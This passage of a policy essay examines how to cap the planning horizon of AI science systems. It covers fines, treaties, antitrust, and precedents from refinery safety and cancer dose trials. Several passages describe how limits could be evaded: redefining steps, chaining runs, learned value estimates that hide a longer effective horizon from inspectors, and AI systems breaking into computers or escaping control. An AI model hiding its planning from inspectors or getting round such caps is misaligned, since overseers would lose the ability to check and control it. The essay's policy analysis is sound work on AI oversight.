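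The developer could also redefine a step. Osogami lets developers propose both the list of actions and the way to count them, expecting them to choose definitions that allow useful work. Developers would do so, but this could weaken the limit. If "make and test this family of alloys" counts as one action and sets off 200 robot operations, a 20-action cap permits 4,000 operations. A regulator could prevent this by defining a step itself, for instance as anything that uses up material or lasts longer than an hour, though the definition would have to differ between a chemistry laboratory and a simulator.

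The third method is to score each experiment with a learned estimate of its long-term value. In the chemist's problem, calibrating the detector immediately provides 0 bits and the crude test provides 0.19. Suppose the system has learned that, with one run left, a calibrated detector is worth 1 bit and a second crude test is worth 0.14. The totals are then 1 bit for calibrating and 0.33 for the crude test, so the system calibrates, as a two-step planner would, although its code examines only one experiment at a time. An inspector who read the selection rule would find a horizon of one. The test that compares choices with one and two runs left would reveal the longer effective horizon, but it would also flag a system that received credit from a human overseer for useful preparation, which a sensible law would allow.

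### How large a fine would have to be

In the invented game between two laboratories, lifting the limit gains a laboratory 40 when its chance of winning alone is 0.9, and costs it 5 in expected accident losses. Suppose a law now forbids lifting, an inspector detects a violation with probability q, and the fine is F. Keeping the limit pays only if

$$qF>40-5\quad\Rightarrow\quad F>\frac{35}{q}$$

| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed |
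|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 70 |
| 1 in 4 | 140 |
| 1 in 10 | 350 |
| 1 in 20 | 700 |

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 140, which is more than the whole prize of 100. A start-up might be unable to pay it. If the most a laboratory can lose is 100, no fine works unless the chance of detection is above 35 per cent. Taking away the prize, for example by cancelling the patent, doesn't solve this, because a laboratory facing a rival that keeps its limit still does better by lifting its own unless the chance of detection is above about 39 per cent. If the fine arrives five years later and the laboratory discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the required fine rises from 140 to about 225.

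Existing fines are small by this measure. With the same one-in-four chance of being fined, California's maximum of $1 million would deter a violation only if the company stood to gain less than $250,000 from it. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which would deter violations worth up to €150 million, far less than a single successful drug can be worth.

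Better detection is therefore valuable, because doubling the chance of catching a violation halves the fine needed to deter it. Employees are probably the best source of information about violations, since they know what reward the company used in training, which outsiders can't see. California's law protects some employees who report serious dangers.

### Borders and open-weight models

If a law binds only one of the two laboratories, that laboratory gets an expected 10 in the game, while its unregulated rival gets 85. The regulated laboratory would then have a strong reason to move its research abroad or lobby for repeal. In the interview with Kraus, Cohen proposes treaties where governments can verify compliance, and export restrictions on the relevant hardware where diplomacy seems unlikely to work. Inspectors can count chips but would find it much harder to check a training setting in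 another country, so an international agreement would probably have to limit computing power even if its purpose was to limit planning.

Trade rules offer little help, because a foreign laboratory could discover a drug with a long-horizon system and sell only the drug in Europe. The EU's research exemption would probably allow this, since the exemption extends to the output of research systems.

Open-weight models would also make a limit hard to enforce domestically. A laboratory can download one and write its own planning code with any horizon it likes, or retrain the model to remove a limit its developer built in. A regulator could still act before release, but afterwards it would have to inspect every user. The EU's code of practice commits developers to protect a model from theft only until they publish its weights, which reflects how little they can do after that.

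Cohen thinks developers should not release open-weight models that pose a substantial risk of critical harm. He compares academics who oppose restrictions on such models with virologists who favour research that makes viruses more dangerous, because both see the benefits of their own work more vividly than the possible harms. His argument concerns a model's dangers in general. An open model that is harmless as a chatbot could still become a long-term planner in someone else's software, and its developer would have to foresee this before deciding whether to release it.

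### Voluntary agreements and competition law

Companies could agree on a limit without a law. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

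Shared alerts could help a little, because mutual restraint is easier to sustain when each side learns quickly what the other is doing. But an alert goes out after something has gone wrong, and a rival could lengthen its systems' planning horizon for years without causing an incident. A signatory also has to worry about Google and Meta, which have made no commitments.

A stricter private agreement might be illegal, because rivals that agree to limit what they offer risk breaking competition law. A company that decides on its own to slow down is usually safe. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive,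 Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

The allegation alone doesn't show that the companies agreed on anything. But even a weak lawsuit could discourage a horizon agreement, because each company gains little from one. In the two-laboratory game, most of the benefit goes to outsiders, and each laboratory gets 50 if both keep their limits and 45 if both lift them. If an agreement added more than 5 in expected legal costs for each laboratory, both would do better without it.

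The US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might reassure companies that they can exchange information about accidents or test methods. Companies would take a much larger antitrust risk if they agreed on how many steps ahead their science systems may plan, since that directly limits the product. A law that set the same limit would largely remove this risk, because a company that obeys it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

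## Precedents from chemical plants and clinical trials

Chemical companies have operated for decades under rules much like a horizon limit. A refinery has to write down how full a tower may get and how hot a reactor may run, even though exceeding those limits can save time or money. These rules are part of process safety, which aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than the falls and cuts that cause most workplace injuries. Cancer trials offer a different precedent, a rule that researchers follow voluntarily. In the first human tests of a drug, most of them still choose doses by a simple method that statisticians consider inefficient.

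### What the American rule requires

In 1984 a toxic release in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people, and in 1989 an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. Congress told two agencies to write rules to prevent such accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees workplace safety, published its rule first, in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to any site that holds more than a set amount of a dangerous substance, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 10,000 pounds of flammable liquid.

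The company first writes down the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow, and what would happen beyond them. A team that includes someone who works with the process then analyses the hazards, including what follows if the alarms and controls fail, and repeats the analysis at least every five years. The operating instructions must explain how to get back within each limit, and the company certifies every year that the instructions are up to date.

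Before any change except swapping a part for an equivalent one, the company must record the technical reason, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. If an incident could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, the company must begin investigating within 48 hours, even if nobody was hurt. It also audits its own compliance every three years.

The government doesn't choose the limits, and a horizon rule could work the same way. A laboratory would propose a cap of, say, ten experiments, explain what might go wrong at eleven, and review in writing any change to the planner, the training reward or the definition of a step. The duty to investigate near misses would be especially useful because it would cover an agent that looked for a way around its restrictions but didn't find one.

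The rule also counts connected vessels as one process, so a company can't escape it by dividing 15,000 pounds of flammable liquid between two linked tanks. Chaining short runs to get around a horizon cap is a similar tactic, but links between runs would be harder to prove, since an inspector can see a pipe more easily than a plan hidden in a file of notes. The rule's guidance does encourage small companies to keep less of a chemical on site because a smaller stock is less hazardous, but shorter runs don't reduce the hazard if the plan carries over from one run to the next.

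### Other rules, and who checks them

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel scheme, the Risk Management Program, to protect people outside the plants. The most dangerous plants have much the same duties as under the workplace rule and must also send the agency their accident history and a worst-case scenario. For BP's refinery in Texas City, the worst case was a release of hydrogen fluoride that could seriously harm people up to 25 miles away. About 550,000 people lived within that distance, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

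Europe's Seveso rules take their name from an Italian town near a plant that released dioxin in 1976. They divide sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. Operators of upper-tier sites must give the authorities a safety report showing that they have identified and controlled their major hazards. The authorities inspect these sites every year unless they have set a different schedule based on risk.

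The American and European systems are fairly similar on paper, but they have differed widely in inspection. When the CSB compared them in 2007, Britain, which applies its own version of the Seveso rules, gave each of its nine refineries a planned inspection of 80 to 150 days every year. In the United States, from 1995 to March 2005, federal inspectors made no planned comprehensive process-safety inspections of refineries, and state inspectors made six. Michigan had two inspectors for about 2,800 sites with the potential for a chemical catastrophe.

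The US EPA tightened its Risk Management Program in 2024, then proposed in February 2026 to undo much of that. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would change, among other things, the duty to consider safer technology. AIHA's *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) lists the agency's reasons, including less duplication, a lighter burden on companies and faster economic growth. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). A company that spent heavily to comply in 2024 may therefore be at a disadvantage to one that waited, and a laboratory facing a new horizon rule might well decide to wait too.

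### Whether the rules prevented accidents

The evidence that these rules work is thin. EHS Today's *Process Safety* describes a 1998 review of large property losses, conducted by the consulting arm of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan. The review found that the number and size of these losses fell sharply from 1992 through 1996, and concluded that process-safety programmes had very likely contributed.

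This was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the timing doesn't fit the American rule well. Companies had until May 1994 to finish a quarter of their first hazard analyses and until May 1997 to finish them all, so losses were already falling before much of the basic work was done. The review also credited programmes in other countries, where the American rule didn't apply. Companies may have improved because Bhopal frightened them, or because insurers asked them to.

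Better evidence would be hard to get because disasters are rare. The United States had about 144 refineries when the CSB reported. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster each year, the country would see one about every seven years, and a rule that halved the risk would reduce that to one every fourteen. Researchers would need many decades to tell the two rates apart. They can count small leaks instead, but companies differ in how carefully they report them.

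Costs are also hard to isolate, since a new valve may serve both safety and production. Spending at the Texas City refinery gives a rough estimate. In 1999 the refinery cut capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45 per cent, implying it had spent about $73 million the year before. That figure covers much more than compliance with the process-safety rule, but leaves out staff time and routine maintenance.

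### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They had been told to fill a 170-foot tower until its gauge read 50 per cent, which meant about 6.5 feet of liquid, and to let liquid flow out to storage. Instead they pumped liquid in for more than three hours with the outlet closed. The gauge couldn't measure anything above about nine feet, and it was faulty. At 1:04 pm the control screen showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet.

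The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to an old drum whose stack opened straight into the air. The liquid shot out of the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably set alight. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the drum. It injured another 180 people and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion.

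The operators had broken a written limit, as they had for years. The CSB examined 19 startups of the unit over five years, including the last one. In 15 of them, the liquid rose beyond the range of the gauge. The high-level alarm went off 65 times and stayed on for more than 50 hours in total. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one startup.

The operators had a sensible reason for overfilling the tower. The liquid level swung wildly during startups, and too little liquid could wreck a furnace. Their training hadn't covered what too much liquid could do. Each startup that ended without a fire must have made overfilling seem a little more normal.

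Computers recorded all of this, and managers could have checked the records. BP had a program to alert managers when a unit went outside its limits, but nobody had ever activated its reporting feature, and the program contained no upper limit for the level in this tower. The CSB counted eight serious incidents involving the drum between 1994 and 2004, two of which the company investigated as safety incidents.

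A cap written into software would resist this kind of drift better than a line in a manual, because a planner capped at ten steps will stop at ten every time. The drift would instead come from staff, who might extend the cap for one failing campaign, get a good result, and do it again for the next. Or they might keep the cap but approve the system's proposals with less and less care. In either case, the written limit would still look intact to an auditor.

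### What was cut, and which warnings BP missed

In 1999, after merging with Amoco, which had owned the Texas City refinery, BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by 25 per cent. The manager of another refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. Between 1998 and 2004, the budget for the training department that served the site fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and its staff from 28 to eight. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option. Late in 2004, BP's executives asked for another 25 per cent cut. Texas City's manager objected and got less than half of the money restored.

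Warnings continued through these years. A study in 2002 raised serious concerns about a major accident, after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years. In 2003 auditors described the plant's condition as poor. Three workers died in 2004, and that November managers showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In January 2005 consultants reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe among the more than a thousand employees they had surveyed. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably die at the site within 12 to 18 months.

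BP responded mostly by telling workers to follow the rules. It judged safety largely by the injury rate, which at Texas City was a third of the industry average. Half of the staff bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, with the injury rate as the only safety measure. That rate includes injuries such as twisted ankles and is a very poor measure of the risk of an explosion. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it counted the dangerous requests its system refused but never checked how far ahead the system had learned to plan.

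BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. In EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*, a spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigation had not listed funding decisions among the root causes. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) reports that the investigation identified four critical factors: the loss of containment, the startup procedures and how staff applied them, the control of work and placing of trailers, and the design of the drum. These findings are partly compatible with the claim that budget cuts harmed safety, because the trailers and the drum explain how people died, and funding helps explain why the drum was still there.

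A rough calculation shows how the cuts could look reasonable at the time. If a disaster costs $1.5 billion, the $33 million cut of 1999 made financial sense unless it raised the yearly chance of disaster by more than 2.2 percentage points, or one extra disaster every 45 years. No manager could learn from experience at one refinery whether a cut had raised the risk that much. Texas City had nine managers in about a decade, and the consultants noted that a manager could put off maintenance because the consequences might come under a later manager.

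The law did little to change this calculation. In the 20 years before the explosion, accidents at the site killed at least ten people, and the workplace regulator collected $77,860 in fines. After the explosion, it found more than 300 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then a record. That was about eight days' profit for the refinery, which had made over $1 billion in 2004. The explosion cost BP far more, but only after the managers had made their choices.

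The rule still has a gap, because it requires a company to review the safety of a new valve but not of a budget cut, a merger or the loss of experienced staff. The CSB asked the regulator to close this gap in 2007. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, which the CSB published in March 2025, still lists the regulator's response as unacceptable. The industry did more on its own, writing standards for keeping light wooden trailers out of hazardous areas, limiting working hours and tracking warning signs other than injuries.

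The same gap would matter for a horizon limit that depends on human review. Suppose six people approve 120 experiments in an eight-hour day, which gives them 24 minutes for each one. If the laboratory cuts the team to two, each approval gets eight minutes. The horizon limit hasn't changed and a person still signs every form, so a rule that covered only software changes would not require a review of the staffing cut.

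### Choosing doses three patients at a time

The first human trial of a cancer drug is usually meant to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Under the "3+3" rule, doctors start by giving three patients a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more patients have severe side effects at a dose, it is too high. The doctors then return to the previous dose, make sure six patients have received it, and accept it if no more than one had a severe side effect.

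Investigators might plan to test a drug at doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams. Three patients take 10 milligrams without trouble. One of three reacts badly to 20, so three more take that dose, and they are fine. At 40, two of three react badly, so the investigators settle on 20 milligrams after treating 12 patients.

If p is the true chance of a severe reaction at some dose, the chance that the trial moves up from it is

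$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2\,(1-p)^3$$

The first term covers three patients without a reaction. The second covers one reaction among the first three and none among the next three.

| True chance of a severe reaction | Chance that the trial raises the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Doctors often aim for a dose at which 20 to 30 per cent of patients react severely. At that level, the rule is not much better than a coin toss at deciding whether to raise the dose.

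One problem with the rule is that it ignores results from earlier doses. Suppose two trials reach 40 milligrams, one with no severe reactions so far and the other with two. If one of the next three patients reacts badly, the rule leads to the same next step in both trials, although the earlier reactions in the second are a reason for more caution. The main alternative, the continual reassessment method, fits a curve relating dose to side effects and updates it with the results from every patient.

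This makes 3+3 an imperfect stand-in for a horizon limit, because it lacks memory, while a horizon limit restricts foresight. The standard continual reassessment method is also a one-step method, since it picks a dose only for the next patients. The comparison can show whether a field will keep a less efficient method when a better one exists, but not how much the field would sacrifice by planning fewer steps ahead.

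### How long the old rule has lasted

*Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 cancer trials published from 2020 to 2022. About 74 per cent used the 3+3 design, down from 88 per cent in an earlier review, and about 10 per cent used designs based on a statistical model. Earlier reviews had found these newer designs in 1.6 per cent of trials from 1991 to 2006 and 5.4 per cent from 2008 to 2014. The review included only published trials with accessible full text, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the change has clearly been slow.

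Statisticians rejected the 3+3 design long ago, and *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports an overwhelming consensus among them that it is not the best choice. *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* compared 84 trials of drugs aimed at particular molecules in cancer cells. Trials using 3+3 gave an average of nine patients a dose above the tolerable maximum, compared with four in trials using a modified continual reassessment method. The number of patients who got too low a dose was similar. However, only six trials used the newer method, and the designs were not assigned at random, so the drugs themselves may explain some of the difference.

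According to *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013), simplicity alone may explain why the 3+3 design has survived. A doctor can explain it in a minute and run it without a computer. A model-based design needs a specialist, which *Phase I trials of antitumour agents* counts as an added cost, and many doctors distrust doses from what looks to them like a black box.

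Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because newer designs do the calculation in advance and give doctors a simple table. In one of them, the Bayesian optimal interval design, a trial that aims for a 30 per cent rate of severe reactions raises the dose if at most 23.6 per cent of the patients on it have had one, and lowers it at 35.9 per cent or more. This is hardly more difficult than 3+3, yet designs of this type accounted for only about 1 per cent of trials from 2014 to 2019. Habit and a shortage of published examples to copy seem to matter a great deal.

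Competition didn't do much to speed up the adoption of better designs either. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in the choice of design between company-funded and academic trials. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes a horizon limit could survive in a competitive field. Drug companies compete for patents worth billions, yet most have kept a method their own statisticians could improve.

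Trial teams kept the 3+3 design because it was easy. To adopt a better design, a hospital has to hire a specialist and persuade its doctors, whereas a laboratory may only need to change a setting in software it already runs to plan further ahead. The laboratory would also see the benefit sooner. It might need a quarter fewer experiments this year, while a company that picks a poor dose may find out years later or never. One-step selection could last as long as 3+3 has in laboratories where one-step selection is the default, but perhaps not in a laboratory that has seen a longer plan work.

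### What Project Optimus changed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, considers model-based designs more likely to find the right maximum dose, according to *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies*. For years the FDA's opinion had little effect on which designs most trials used.

In 2021 the FDA started Project Optimus to reconsider whether cancer drug trials should search for a maximum dose. Older chemotherapy generally works best near the highest dose patients can tolerate. Many newer drugs work just as well at much lower doses, and patients take them for months or years, so even milder side effects wear patients down. The FDA now expects companies to compare several doses, preferably in a randomized trial, before they apply for approval. When it approved the lung cancer drug sotorasib in 2021 at 960 milligrams a day, it required the company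 to test 240 milligrams as well.

Project Optimus still allows the 3+3 design, but the result matters less because the highest tolerable dose is no longer automatically the one that goes on sale. Comparing doses takes extra time and patients. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks a delay or a refusal, and its rivals face the same risk if they ignore it. This gives companies a much stronger incentive to change than telling them that a better method exists.

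### How well the comparison holds

These industries accepted limits partly because accidents were visible, compliance was measurable, operators paid for much of the damage, and rivals faced the same rule.

| | Chemical plants | First cancer trials | Horizon limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible accidents | Yes, at once | Mostly, within weeks | Some, perhaps years later |
| Measurable limit | Yes, if the gauges work | Yes | Running time yes, planning only partly |
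| Operator pays | For much of the damage | For some of it | For little of it |
| Rivals under the same rule | Within a country | Wherever they seek the same approval | Not at present |

Only some of the accidents that horizon limits are meant to prevent would be easy to see. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers causes an obvious incident, and OpenAI tightened its controls after one. But a plan that works towards harm over many experiments could look like good research until near the end. Texas City also suggests that visible accidents are better at producing rules than at keeping people careful. Everyone there knew what an explosion could do, but they still drew the wrong lesson from 18 startups without one.

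Some limits are easier to monitor than others. Logs can show how long a system has run without review about as clearly as a working gauge shows the liquid level in a tower, but they don't show how far ahead a trained system plans. Of the possible limits, a cap on unreviewed running time is therefore most like a process-safety rule.

The comparison is weakest on liability. BP lost more than $1.5 billion, and even the prospect of such a loss didn't stop it from cutting its maintenance budget. If a laboratory's system escaped control, no court could make the laboratory pay for all the harm to outsiders, so it would have less reason to be careful than BP had, unless an insurer or a regulator made it pay for the risk in advance.

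No law yet holds all competitors to the same planning horizon, but drug regulation shows how one country could influence competitors abroad. A company can run its trials anywhere, but it has to satisfy the FDA before it sells in the United States, and the agency can inspect the trial sites and their records. A government could in principle require similar records of how an AI system discovered a drug, and refuse approval if the system had run for too long without review. This would be an odd use of drug law, because the length of the AI's plan doesn't make the drug more dangerous to patients. It also wouldn't cover discoveries that need no approval, such as a better battery or a faster chip.
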